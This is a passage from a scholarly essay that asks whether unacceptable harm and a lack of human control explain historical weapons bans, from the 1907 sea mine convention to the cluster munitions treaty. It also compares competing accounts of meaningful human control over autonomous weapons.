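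Cluster munitions have continued to cause casualties outside the treaty. In 2025 they killed or wounded at least 1,063 people, the third-highest annual toll on record after a peak of 1,172 in 2022, according to Reuters' *Cluster bomb casualties near record, driven by war in Ukraine*. These figures come from the Cluster Munition Coalition, whose annual report found that 87 per cent of the casualties in 2025 were civilians. Human Rights Watch argues in *Cluster Munitions* (2026) that the increase in civilian casualties should prompt the treaty's members to act together.

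Most of the 2025 casualties were in Ukraine, and *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (Carey, 2026) links the toll to the wars there and in the Middle East. Bomblets can injure people as they land during a war as well as years later, so the comparison with landmines covers only part of the harm. The harm on landing depends heavily on where armies aim these weapons, which cover a wide area.

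Russia, which has not joined the treaty, maintains that cluster munitions are lawful and that the humanitarian problems come from improper use. In the early 1970s, some experts similarly argued that only the use of a weapon could be indiscriminate, never the weapon itself. Additional Protocol I, adopted in 1977, went against this view. But a casualty count alone cannot show how much of the harm comes from the bomblets and how much from a decision to fire into a town. Heavy explosives also kill many civilians in towns, and no treaty bans them.

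### Who decides what is unacceptable

Military lawyers are supposed to be the first to judge whether a new weapon is lawful, when their governments review it. In 2001 the ICRC knew of only a few countries with formal review procedures, including Australia, Germany, Norway, Sweden and the United States. Demeyere and Ruys observe that these reviews appear to take place in private. A lawyer reviewing a blinding laser in 1990 would have had to compare permanent blindness with the mixture of deaths and treatable wounds that bullets cause. The general rule provides no method for making that comparison, so two competent lawyers could have reached opposite conclusions, and outsiders might never have learned why.

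Doctors would at least publish their measurements. Incendiary weapons look unacceptable under the SIrUS criteria, because 18.6 per cent of burn patients died in hospital and the limit was 5 per cent. But there were only 102 such patients, and some may not have been burned by incendiary weapons. States have restricted these weapons but not banned them. The World Medical Association endorsed the SIrUS criteria in 1998 but also held that no weapon was medically acceptable to physicians. Coupland maintained that doctors were making neither a moral nor a legal judgement. They could report how often patients died, but choosing 5 per cent as the legal limit required more than medical knowledge.

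According to the ICRC's *Weapons of a Nature to Cause Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering*, France and Russia told the International Court of Justice that the rule on unnecessary suffering could prohibit a weapon only if states chose to ban it by treaty. Most of the other states that made submissions set no such condition, and the court assessed nuclear weapons under the rule. In practice, though, states have kept considerable control over which weapons are banned. The statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a crime to use weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, but only if they are listed in an annex, which states had still not written when Watts examined the matter in 2015.

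States can change their minds about whether a weapon is acceptable, as some have with landmines. Five European states have left the mine ban treaty: Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland. Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million anti-personnel mines, and Finland plans to start producing a million of them in 2028, The National reports. These governments have changed their view of their military needs, although the injuries mines cause are the same as before. They are weighing that harm against defence, whereas the treaty forbids the weapon under any circumstances. Lebanon, by contrast, joined the treaty during a conflict.

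The Martens Clause offers a way to appeal past governments to the public conscience. Human Rights Watch notes that the states that adopted the 2017 nuclear ban relied on both of the clause's standards, humanity and public conscience, when they condemned any use of nuclear weapons in its preamble. But the clause gives no method for deciding whose conscience counts or how to measure it. In a 1996 opinion, the International Court of Justice recognised the clause as customary law but could not conclude that nuclear weapons were illegal in themselves.

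Public feeling against a weapon also tends to come late, after it has injured people. Coupland hoped that medical criteria would let people recognise an abhorrent weapon before an army deployed it. Governments did act early against blinding lasers, but mass outrage played little part. The ICRC persuaded them mainly with expert evidence, while the campaign against landmines could show the public people who had already lost their legs.

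## The control criterion: from sea mines to meaningful human control

Evidence about harm comes from hospitals and casualty counts. Nobody can measure a loss of control that way, so the case for the control criterion depends on what treaties require and on the reasons states gave for them. Those texts use the word "control" in different senses. A person may or may not be able to decide four things about a weapon:

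- when it fires
- whom it hits
- how far its effects spread
- how long it stays dangerous.

A weapon can be controlled in one of these ways but not in another. A soldier who buries a mine whose battery dies after a day has decided how long it will stay dangerous, but not when it will explode or who will step on it.

### Sea mines

The oldest precedent in Human Rights Watch's 2016 memorandum is the 1907 Hague Convention on automatic submarine contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. In the text published by the U.S. State Department, Article 1 forbids unanchored mines unless they are designed to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Human Rights Watch infers from this that sea mines become unacceptably dangerous without human control.

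The rule sets a time limit, although its wording links control with danger. Even during that hour, the crew that laid the mine does not decide when it explodes or which ship it sinks, because any hull that touches it will set it off. The convention does not define "control", which presumably means something like staying close enough to watch the mine, warn other ships or recover it.

The rest of Article 1 also deals with weapons that stay dangerous after going astray. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo must become harmless once it has missed. The delegates did not want live explosives drifting after an attack had failed. They cannot have been objecting to the way a torpedo finds its target, since a person aims it at a chosen ship.

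A moored mine that stays in place, by contrast, may remain a danger to ships for months with no operator. Article 3 requires the warring parties to "do their utmost" to make such mines harmless within a limited time. If the mines are no longer under surveillance, the parties must announce the danger zone as soon as military needs permit.

According to the preamble, the convention was meant to protect peaceful shipping, but it was "impossible to forbid" the mines altogether. China told the conference that mines left over from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 had killed an estimated 500 to 600 Chinese civilians at sea. Britain had proposed banning unanchored mines outright, and the one-hour limit was a compromise.

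The convention was weak even for its time. It applied only if every country fighting in a war had joined it, and states that did not yet own suitable mines only promised to convert their stocks as soon as possible. The article *1907 Hague Convention VIII* finds that the treaty has not strictly applied in any war since 1907. Its rules also don't cover modern influence mines, which detect a ship without touching it. The article still concludes that the convention has influenced customary law on sea mines.

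The convention is a better precedent for time limits on autonomous weapons than for a ban. The delegates accepted mines that struck without a human decision, but tried to keep them from drifting and from staying active after they had served their purpose.

### Landmines

The 1997 Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, is a closer precedent because its ban depends on what sets the weapon off. It defines an anti-personnel mine as one designed to explode from the "presence, proximity or contact of a person". Command-detonated mines, which a soldier sets off by remote control, stay legal because they fall outside this definition, not because a separate clause permits them.

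Whether the treaty covers a Claymore, a mine that sprays fragments in one direction, depends on the trigger. Human Rights Watch notes that the treaty covers a Claymore with a tripwire but not one that a soldier detonates on command. The fragments do the same damage in both cases, so the injury can't be the reason for treating the two differently.

The 1997 treaty's definition also makes no exception for victim-activated mines that destroy or deactivate themselves after a set period, which the CCW's 1996 rules had let armies lay outside fenced areas. The 1996 rules covered mines "primarily designed" to be exploded by a person, which left room to argue that a mine with some other main purpose did not count. The 1997 definition omits "primarily", which makes that argument much harder.

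The negotiators' reason for drawing the line at the trigger is less clear. Human Rights Watch's best evidence that the reason was control is an email that a Canadian official sent in 2002, five years after states adopted the treaty. It describes command-detonated mines as controlled by "a soldier who assesses the situation and makes a deliberate decision". The email shows how one member later understood the line, but it is only weak evidence of what the negotiators were thinking.

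The treaty's preamble gives a different reason. It describes mines that kill or maim hundreds of people a week, most of them civilians, and that have severe consequences for years after armies lay them. It does not mention the lack of an operator. The treaty uses the word "control" only for stockpiles, territory and people under a state's authority. Human Rights Watch itself adds that victim-activated mines threaten non-combatants more than command-detonated ones do. The treaty makes a human decision the legal test, but its stated purpose is to prevent harm.

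### Gas and germs

For chemical and biological weapons, the main evidence is the United Nations' *Chemical and Bacteriological (Biological) Weapons and the Effects of Their Possible Use* (1969), a unanimous report by fourteen experts from countries on both sides of the Cold War. Human Rights Watch quotes the experts' statement that "controllability … is a most important consideration" in the use of these weapons, but omits the preceding sentence, which defines controllability as "the ability to predict the extent and nature of the damage". A footnote in the memorandum describes how wind and animals can spread the agents. The omission still matters because the experts' definition does not depend on whether a person or a machine chooses the target.

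The experts' examples all concern what happens after release. An attacker would probably spray the agent into the air, so control would depend on the accuracy of the weather forecast. Travellers and migratory birds could carry some germs far from the area attacked. Chemicals don't multiply as germs do, but large quantities could reach underground water and harm people hundreds of kilometres away. The experts cited the insecticide DDT, which had been found in the tissues of Antarctic penguins, as an extreme case of how far a man-made chemical can travel. Depending on conditions, an attack might be devastating or have almost no effect, and it might harm the side that launched it.

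More human involvement in the attack would solve none of these problems. According to the memorandum, people choose when to launch a chemical or biological attack and what to target first, but lose control after that.

The experts called controllability important to the use of these agents "as weapons", which is also a military concern, because a general cannot easily plan around a weapon whose results depend on tomorrow's wind. States might have given up such weapons partly because they were unreliable, but that can't be the only reason. By the official figures the experts cite, gas caused about 1.3 million casualties in the First World War, around 100,000 of them fatal, and the resulting outrage led to the 1925 ban on its use.

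In December 1969 the General Assembly took up the experts' report. Its main resolution called chemical and biological methods of warfare "inherently reprehensible" because their effects were "often uncontrollable and unpredictable" and might injure combatants and non-combatants alike, and because any use carried a serious risk of escalation (UN General Assembly, *Question of Chemical and Bacteriological (Biological) Weapons*, 1969).

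The resolution passed by 80 votes to 3, with 36 abstentions. The UN General Assembly's voting record lists Australia, Portugal and the United States as the opponents. Their votes are poor evidence that they thought the weapons controllable. The resolution declared the use of any chemical agent in war unlawful if its toxic effects might harm people, animals or plants, and *Chemical and Biological Weapons* explains that the United States had not yet decided whether to give up irritant gases and herbicides. In committee, delegates voted separately on only one paragraph, about the scope of the 1925 protocol, and approved it by 57 votes to 10, with 24 abstentions. No delegation asked for a separate vote on the words "uncontrollable and unpredictable".

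For the same reason, the 80 votes in favour don't show that every supporter was motivated by the problem of control. The competing drafts referred to a threat to mankind, the danger of escalation and the prospects for general disarmament, but none gave uncontrollable effects as a reason for action.

The reasoning had changed again by 1972, when states agreed to ban the possession of biological weapons. The convention's preamble, reproduced on the Dutch government site Overheid.nl (1981), calls them "dangerous weapons of mass destruction" and their use repugnant to the conscience of mankind. It does not repeat the 1969 language about uncontrollable effects. This history supports Human Rights Watch's 2016 claim that worries about control led "in part" to the bans, but not Docherty's later claim that they did so "in large part".

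The memorandum's military sources are also about effects. Bernard Brungs, a US Army Reserve colonel, wrote in 1964 that biological warfare must be rejected as immoral when it "escapes completely from human control". He thought this was true of only some biological weapons, as a footnote in the memorandum makes clear.

The three texts therefore deal with different kinds of control:

| Text | When the weapon fires | Whom it hits | How far effects spread | How long it stays dangerous |
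|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1907 sea mine convention | Left to the ship that touches the mine | No mines laid solely to intercept merchant ships | Not covered | The main subject |
| 1997 mine ban | The legal test | The stated concern, since most victims are civilians | Not covered | A stated concern, but a time limit does not make a mine legal |
| 1969 resolution | Not covered | A concern, because effects reach non-combatants | The main subject | Not covered |

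### The idea of meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" is much newer than these treaties. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) traces it to a 2013 paper on British policy by Article 36, a campaign group in the UK that shares its name with the rule on reviewing new weapons. Article 36's paper set three requirements. The people planning an attack must have adequate information about the target, the surroundings and the weapon's effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be answerable for the outcome.

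In a background paper for the April 2016 CCW meeting, Article 36 derived the idea of meaningful human control from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts them to, without understanding what is happening, does not really control the weapon. If both are true, a rule must require human control that is more than nominal. The group used "meaningful" to mark a threshold that states still had to define, and said that "appropriate", "effective" or "necessary" would also leave that threshold undefined.

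The second premise goes beyond the old treaties. The mine ban allows a command-detonated mine if a soldier sets it off, however carelessly the soldier looked first. But under Article 36's approach, a soldier who fired every time a light came on would not be in control.

The paper also makes a legal argument based on the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, which apply to people who plan or decide on an "attack". A machine can respond to heat patterns typical of armoured vehicles, but only a person can apply the law. Article 36 concludes that people must make a legal judgement about each attack and be able to act on it in time, so a weapon must not go on from one attack to the next without a new human judgement.

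However, one attack may involve several strikes on several objects, which creates a loophole. If an army sent a hundred drones over a province for a week and called it one attack, a single judgement at the start might appear to satisfy the law. Article 36 worries that autonomous weapons will encourage armies to stretch the concept of an attack in this way. It demands control over "individual attacks" to keep legal judgement tied to particular places and times.

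Human Rights Watch finds a similar emphasis in a 1986 judgment of the International Court of Justice. The United States had financed, organised and trained the contra rebels in Nicaragua, and had helped select their targets. The court did not hold it responsible for the rebels' violations, because that would have required effective control over the specific operations in which they occurred. The judges thus distinguished general influence from control over particular acts. But directing rebels, who can disobey, is different from a commander's control over a machine.

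According to Article 36, control depends on the surroundings as well as the technology. A weapon that behaves reliably on a test range may be unpredictable in a town, where people come and go. In equally complex surroundings, a weapon that operates over a larger area or for longer is less predictable, so its user has less control over it. A large area of open sea may still be easier to understand than a small area on land.

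### Competing accounts

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts that campaigns on the issue, proposed a much stricter standard in 2014. A commander would need "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and enough time to deliberate about the target. The standard would also require a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly.

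Horowitz and Scharre, then analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, object that hardly any weapon in history would meet this definition. People have attacked targets they could not fully observe since at least the invention of the catapult, and nobody can call back a stone after slinging it. In their view, such a definition cannot identify what is new about autonomy.

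They started instead from the ways soldiers use accepted weapons. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range has seconds to decide and relies entirely on sensors and computers, yet few people would say the pilot has lost control. They drew three components of meaningful human control from such cases: operators make informed and conscious decisions to use the weapon; they know enough about the target, weapon and context to ensure that the use is lawful; and good design, testing and training make the weapon controllable.

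This standard is practical, and it explains why pressing a button whenever a light comes on is not enough. Its weakness is that it treats current practice as the measure of adequate control. Horowitz and Scharre took the acceptance of existing autonomous defences against missiles, rockets or aircraft, which at least 30 countries had when they wrote, as a reason to count these systems as controlled. Someone who thinks armies already delegate too much would reject that starting point. Horowitz and Scharre also mention that an American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003, killing the pilots.

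The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven took a more abstract approach in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted a theory of free will, on which people control what they do if they can respond to reasons and the action is properly their own. Applied to machines, the theory yields two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
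- **Tracing:** the outcome must lead back to at least one person, in design or in use, who understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for it.

Suppose a commander sends a weapon to destroy a tank, but would want it to hold fire if an ambulance pulled up alongside. A weapon that fires anyway fails the tracking condition, even if a person approved the launch, while one that reliably held fire could satisfy it without human supervision. Human intervention at the moment of firing is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for control in this sense. Such control is hard to test for because no army can list every reason that might matter in battle and check in advance that a weapon will respond to each one.

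In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini identify three roles that a human should play. The human acts as a fail-safe, stopping a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians. The human also ensures that someone can be held accountable for a violation, and exercises moral agency so that a machine does not make the decision to take a life.

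Better engineering might reduce the need for a fail-safe, and new liability rules might make it easier to hold someone accountable. But neither would supply moral agency, because that requires a person to make the decision, however accurate the machine becomes. Amoroso and Tamburrini want people to choose the targets by default, but they would let states agree on exceptions, such as defences against incoming missiles, where a supervisor with a veto might be enough.

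*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and colleagues, 2020), a report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, groups practical measures of control into three kinds. An army can limit the weapon, for instance the types of target it may strike and the area and time in which it operates. It can control the surroundings, perhaps with barriers or warnings that keep civilians away. And it can have people supervise the weapon and switch it off. An army might combine these measures. A weapon with no supervisor, for example, would need tighter limits on place and time.

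| Account | What a person must do | What it allows a machine to do |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Judge each attack and be able to act on that judgement in time | Strike several objects within one limited attack |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Decide to use the weapon, knowing enough to ensure that the use is lawful | Select targets, if trained users understand how the weapon behaves |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Understand the system and take responsibility for it, in design or in use | Select targets, if it responds to the right reasons |
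| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Choose the targets, unless states have agreed on an exception | Select targets under a human veto in the exceptional cases |
| SIPRI and the ICRC | Set limits on the weapon and its surroundings, and supervise where necessary | Select targets within those limits |

None of these accounts requires a person to approve every shot in all circumstances. They differ mainly on how much a judgement made in advance can cover. Someone who activates a weapon for ten minutes over an empty stretch of sea knows roughly what it will meet, but if the weapon were active over a busy road, that judgement would be little better than a guess after ten days.

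### The American standard

The United States prefers the word "judgment" to "control". Its policy, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive dates from November 2012. As of March 2026, its most recent update was from January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

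The "appropriate" level varies with the weapon and the situation. According to the Congressional Research Service, the standard requires broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. When the U.S. Department of Defense announced the 2023 version, it said that people who authorise or operate the weapon must also act with appropriate care and follow the law of war.

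According to an article on the military affairs site War on the Rocks, the directive does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon. People exercise judgement when they authorise force, before the weapon is deployed. The article criticises the phrase human "in the loop" because it implies continuous oversight, which even conventional weapons do not have.

Human Rights Watch accepts that "judgment" and "control" seem to aim at the same idea, but argues that "control" is more likely to mean that a person can reverse a machine's decision about a particular attack. Someone can use good judgment in launching a weapon and still have no way to stop it ten minutes later. Israel, which also prefers "judgment", has argued that the design, testing and deployment of weapons already involve enough of it, so a new requirement is unnecessary.

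A soldier who lays a mine also exercises judgement in advance, and may choose the place carefully and know the law. If judgement before deployment were always enough, a victim-activated mine could meet the control criterion. The U.S. Department of Defense excludes mines from the directive, but the example shows how far the American standard is from the one states set when they agreed to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997.

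American allies use other wordings. NATO's principles include the phrase "appropriate levels of judgment and care". British policy requires "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army professional education site. In a related document, Britain promises "meaningful human control" through human involvement suited to the context, so a government can evidently adopt the campaigners' phrase without accepting their conclusions.

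The US directive may soon change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the department 90 days to update it and required annual reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. That same month, a Senate committee moved to write the existing standard into law. Its draft defence bill would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

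Military doctrine is moving towards less human involvement. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* (2026) reports that the armed forces revised their targeting principles in April. The new version foresees a shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

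### Whether "control" has changed its meaning

The argument from past bans works only if "control" means the same thing for the banned weapons as for autonomous ones. If it means predicting the damage for banned weapons but deciding on each attack for autonomous ones, the argument relies on two different meanings of the word.

The charge is serious for germ weapons. A commander who orders a plague attack takes a positive human action, chooses the first target and can stand trial for the result, but he still lacks control in the sense the experts defined in 1969. When a ship's gun fires at incoming missiles over open sea, nobody decides on each shot, but the crew can predict fairly well what the gun will hit and how far the damage will reach. Human Rights Watch switches from one meaning of control to the other when it compares autonomous weapons with gas and germs.

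The 1907 convention has a similar problem. The delegates restricted drifting mines but accepted moored ones, which explode without a human decision, so they cannot have thought that a person must decide on each explosion.

Land mines are the exception. A person stepping on a pressure plate and a sensor reading that matches a target profile are the same kind of event, because each triggers a weapon without an operator's decision at that moment. The charge of equivocation therefore has little force against this comparison.

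The best reply to the charge is that all four kinds of control serve the same purpose, which is to let people foresee and limit what an attack will do. The law of war assumes that people can do this. A commander must judge in advance whether civilian harm would be excessive, and cannot do so without a reasonable idea of who will get hurt. This judgement may fail because gas drifts, a mine outlasts the battle, or a weapon searches an area long enough for people to enter or leave. In each case the person responsible for the attack cannot do what the law requires.

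In a 2016 paper, Article 36 describes predictability as the link between what a commander intends and what is likely to happen, and says that control declines as a weapon operates over a larger area or for longer. This account is close to the 1969 definition, which fits autonomous weapons without any change. The "extent and nature of the damage" depends on what the weapon strikes, so a user who cannot predict its targets cannot predict the damage.

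If this reply succeeds, the old treaties share a rationale, but they are precedents only against weapons whose targets are hard to predict. They would not count against a ship's gun, and they might not count against a weapon used on land under strict limits on area, time and type of target. The 1907 delegates used limits of that kind, as do SIPRI and the ICRC.

The reply also offers nothing to people who think, on moral grounds, that a human must make the decision to kill. More predictable weapons would weaken the objection based on foresight, but the need for moral agency that Amoroso and Tamburrini describe would remain. The mine ban's broad definition doesn't show that its negotiators valued a human decision for its own sake. The definition would cover even a mine that could reliably tell soldiers from civilians, but the negotiators had no such mine to consider, and a rule about triggers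 is easier to check than a rule about accuracy.

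## Whether the two criteria explain which weapons were banned

If unacceptable harm and a lack of human control explain past bans, the weapons states banned should have these features, and the weapons they left legal should mostly lack them. The table below scores fourteen weapons. In the harm column, "yes" means governments or doctors have condemned the injuries the weapon causes to soldiers or civilians. In the control column, "yes" means people cannot adequately decide when the weapon fires, whom it hits, how far its effects spread or how long it stays dangerous.

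| Weapon | Unacceptable harm? | Outside human control? | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploding bullets | Yes, to soldiers | No, a soldier aims them | Banned 1868 |
| Expanding bullets | Yes, to soldiers | No, a soldier aims them | Banned 1899 |
| X-ray-invisible fragments | Yes, to soldiers | No, they fly like other fragments | Banned 1980 |
| Blinding lasers | Yes, to soldiers | No, a soldier aims them | Banned 1995 |
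| Chemical weapons | Yes, to both | Yes, gas drifts | Banned 1925 and 1993 |
| Biological weapons | Yes, to both | Yes, disease spreads | Banned 1925 and 1972 |
| Anti-personnel mines | Yes, to both | Yes, the victim sets them off, even years later | Banned 1997 |
| Cluster munitions | Yes, to civilians | Yes, they scatter widely and leave duds | Banned 2008 |
| Anti-vehicle mines | Partly, civilian vehicles can set them off | Yes, no operator, and they can outlast the war | Legal with limits |
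| Sea mines | Partly, they can sink civilian ships | Yes, any ship may set them off | Legal with limits |
| Close-in defence guns | No, crews mostly use them far from civilians | Partly, no decision on each shot, but a crew supervises | Legal |
| Radar-seeking loitering munitions | No, their targets are military radars | Partly, a person picks the area, the weapon finds the radar | Legal |
| Incendiary weapons | Yes, to both | Partly, soldiers aim them, but fire spreads | Some uses banned |
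| Heavy explosives in cities | Yes, to civilians | Partly, soldiers aim them, but the blast reaches far | Legal under the general rules |

All eight banned weapons meet the harm criterion, but only four meet the control criterion. The other four are the ones states banned to spare soldiers. Docherty (2009) observes in *Breaking New Ground* that early weapons treaties were meant to reduce superfluous injury to soldiers, while later ones dealt mainly with the suffering of civilians. The control criterion fits the later treaties much better.

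Cluster munitions belong to that group. According to a legal note published by the United Nations, the argument from unnecessary suffering has "only ever been weakly advanced" against them, because they wound soldiers much as other fragmentation weapons do. Opponents object to where and when the bomblets explode. Docherty cites UN estimates that Israel scattered four million bomblets over southern Lebanon in 2006 and left about a million unexploded, although deminers later halved the second figure. Israel fired most of the bomblets in the last 72 hours of the war, when it knew a ceasefire was coming.

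The anti-vehicle mine is the hardest legal weapon to reconcile with the control criterion. Nobody decides when it explodes, and a bus or a farmer's truck can set it off. States nevertheless distinguished it from the anti-personnel mine in 1996 and again in 1997. Crootof (2015) points out in *The Killer Robots Are Here* that the 1997 ban does not cover even anti-vehicle mines fitted with a device that explodes when someone tampers with the mine.

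Defence guns and loitering munitions score "partly" because of how people use them. Crootof argues that a commander who launches an Israeli Harpy can still take responsibility for judging proportionality, because little time passes between launch and strike. This argument weakens the longer the weapon circles, because the commander has to allow for what may happen before it strikes.

Heavy explosives raise the opposite problem, since soldiers aim them and still kill many civilians. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, describes how bombing and shelling towns also cuts off water, electricity, health care and education. States have responded with a political declaration, which is not legally binding. A treaty banning the weapons themselves would cover much of an ordinary army's artillery and bombs, including those it might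 use far from civilians, such as against a desert airfield.

Nuclear weapons are a separate case because states have deliberately kept them outside the ordinary law on weapons. When France and Britain joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, they declared that its new rules covered only conventional weapons, according to Watts. The United States made a similar statement when it signed, though it accepted that the older general principles still applied.

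Nuclear weapons score at least as badly on both criteria as any weapon in the table. They kill on a vast scale, and their fallout drifts like gas. A 2017 treaty bans them, but no state that has them has joined it. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, compare them with chemical weapons, which are less horrible but which most states have given up. They attribute the difference to the decisive advantage that nuclear weapons give their owners. States have therefore kept a weapon they think their survival depends on, despite extreme harm and loss of control.

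### The cluster munitions exemption

The hardest case for the control criterion is a clause in one of the treaties that campaigners cite. The Convention on Cluster Munitions covers munitions that release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. Article 2(2)(c) exempts a munition that has all of these features:

- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms
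- each can detect and engage a single target object
- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism
- each has an electronic feature that deactivates it.

Suppose an army fires such a munition at a column of tanks. The munition releases a few submunitions above the column, and each one searches the ground until its sensor finds an object that matches a vehicle's profile, then fires at it. The soldiers chose to attack the column, but nobody chose which tank each submunition would fire at. The ICRC lists these sensor-fused munitions among the autonomous weapons already in use.

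An ordinary bomblet has no such sensor and explodes roughly where it lands. The treaty bans it but allows the kind that finds its own target, so target-sensing counted in the weapon's favour. Campaigners against autonomous weapons object to this same use of a sensor to select targets.

The clause opens with its purpose, "to avoid indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions". The limit on numbers and the sensor reduce how many places the weapon can hit by mistake. The two electronic features limit how long it stays dangerous. All of these help the user foresee and limit the damage, which is one form of control, and a bomblet with a sensor can give the user more of it than one that falls at random. None of the five conditions requires a person to choose the target.

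The text published by the United Nations also exempts munitions designed exclusively for air defence, again without requiring a human decision.

Principle and national interest both influenced the clause. *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won* (Borrie, 2008) describes a loose group of governments, mostly allies of the United States, that feared losing sensor-fused weapons they owned or wanted to buy. France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain were especially active in it. At the Vienna conference in December 2007, some of these governments argued that accurate and reliable cluster munitions should stay legal, and cited the ICRC in support.

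The ICRC replied sharply that they had misread it. It had described inaccuracy and unreliability as the marks of an unacceptable weapon, not as tests a government could use to win an exemption. None of the proposals to exempt weapons for their reliability, small number of submunitions or sensors won wide agreement. The conference left a place in the definition for a possible exemption, and the final treaty added a clause there that requires several of these features together. Docherty describes the conditions as "specific and cumulative".

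This history makes the exemption weaker evidence of what governments thought about machines selecting targets. Some governments wanted to keep particular weapons, and others accepted a narrow exception to get a treaty. The exemption is still some evidence, because even the governments that opposed wide exemptions adopted a text under which a weapon could be exempt even if no human chose its targets.

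Campaigners have a good reply, because the clause refers to a target "object". The ICRC quotes a legal commentary, whose lead author is Docherty, that takes this to mean weapons used against vehicles or equipment, not people. The Government of Canada's *Prohibiting Cluster Munitions Act* (2014) uses similar words, "a target that is a single object". On this reading, a government could not cite the exemption to defend a drone that targets individual soldiers.

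The reply partly defends the campaigners' case, but it also changes it. If states allow weapons that use sensors to select tanks but forbid those that select people, they are distinguishing weapons by their targets, since human control is equally lacking in both. The distinction is also less clear in battle, because tanks have crews and a sensor may mistake a civilian lorry for a military one. The exemption therefore fits the ICRC's proposal to ban autonomous weapons that target people or have unpredictable effects and to restrict the rest, but it is a poor precedent for banning every weapon that selects its own targets.

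### Which reading survives

States have banned exploding bullets, expanding bullets, weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, and blinding lasers, even though soldiers could aim them. A ban therefore does not require both unacceptable harm and a loss of human control.

This reading could still hold if it applied only to bans that protect civilians. Chemical weapons, biological weapons, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions all meet both criteria. But these four bans are not independent evidence. The 1925 protocol dealt with chemical and biological weapons together, and Scharre and Lamberth think the success of the mine ban probably made the cluster munitions ban possible. The pattern may come from two decisions that states later extended.

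The criteria also fail to explain the bans if meeting either one is enough, because states have considered banning weapons that meet one of them and deliberately left them legal. Incendiary weapons cause terrible burns, and campaigners pressed hard for a ban, but governments agreed only to limit their use near civilians. Anti-vehicle mines have no operator, and governments twice chose to treat them more leniently than anti-personnel mines. In 1907, governments also rejected a British proposal to ban unanchored sea mines.

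The remaining interpretation is that control matters because losing it leads to harm. If this is right, states will tolerate uncontrolled weapons that they believe do no unacceptable harm, and they have tolerated defensive guns, the Harpy and sensor-fused munitions. A ban on an uncontrolled weapon that states thought harmless to civilians would be a counterexample.

The closest candidate for a counterexample is the anti-personnel mine that destroys or deactivates itself after a set time. Crootof reports that the United States argued such "smart" mines were not indiscriminate, but the 1997 treaty bans them anyway. This would refute the reading only if the governments that wrote the treaty had accepted the American argument. They may have doubted that the mechanisms would work, and self-destructing bomblets later performed poorly in Lebanon, which supports that doubt. They may also have wanted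 a rule without exceptions.

However, the surviving reading has passed only a fairly easy test. Diplomats rarely spend years negotiating against a weapon they think harms nobody, so counterexamples would be scarce even if some governments did value human control for its own sake. It also doesn't help much in predicting when states will act. Seven states proposed a ban on cluster munitions in 1974, but governments didn't adopt one until 2008. Bomblets were injuring civilians throughout that period, so something other than harm must explain the delay.

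### Rival explanations

Before she worked on autonomous weapons, Docherty (2007) offered a wider explanation in *A Historical Argument for a Cluster Munitions Convention*. She identified three conditions for starting treaty negotiations: documented humanitarian harm, widespread public concern and declining military utility. Lack of control is not a separate condition, though it could be a cause of the harm.

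Other researchers have compared successful and failed attempts to restrict weapons. The legal scholars Crootof and Watts examined the features of weapons and of the rules against them. Scharre and Lamberth, at the Center for a New American Security, studied cases from ancient times to the present. In *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, Rosert and Sauer (2020) compared the campaigns against blinding lasers, anti-personnel mines and autonomous weapons.

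| Study | Question | Factors |
|---|---|---|
| Crootof | Which bans succeed? | Unnecessary suffering; indiscriminate effects; low effectiveness; other means to the same end; a clear, narrow rule; earlier regulation; public concern; commitment by states |
| Watts | Which weapons resist regulation? | Effectiveness; novelty; how widely armies have deployed the weapon; whether ordinary medicine can treat the wounds; disruption of the balance of power; notoriety |
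| Scharre and Lamberth | When does arms control work? | Military value weighed against "horribleness"; clarity of the rule; ability to comply; ability to verify; number of states needed |
| Rosert and Sauer | Which campaign strategies work? | How campaigners describe the problem; pressure and coalitions; choice of negotiating forum |

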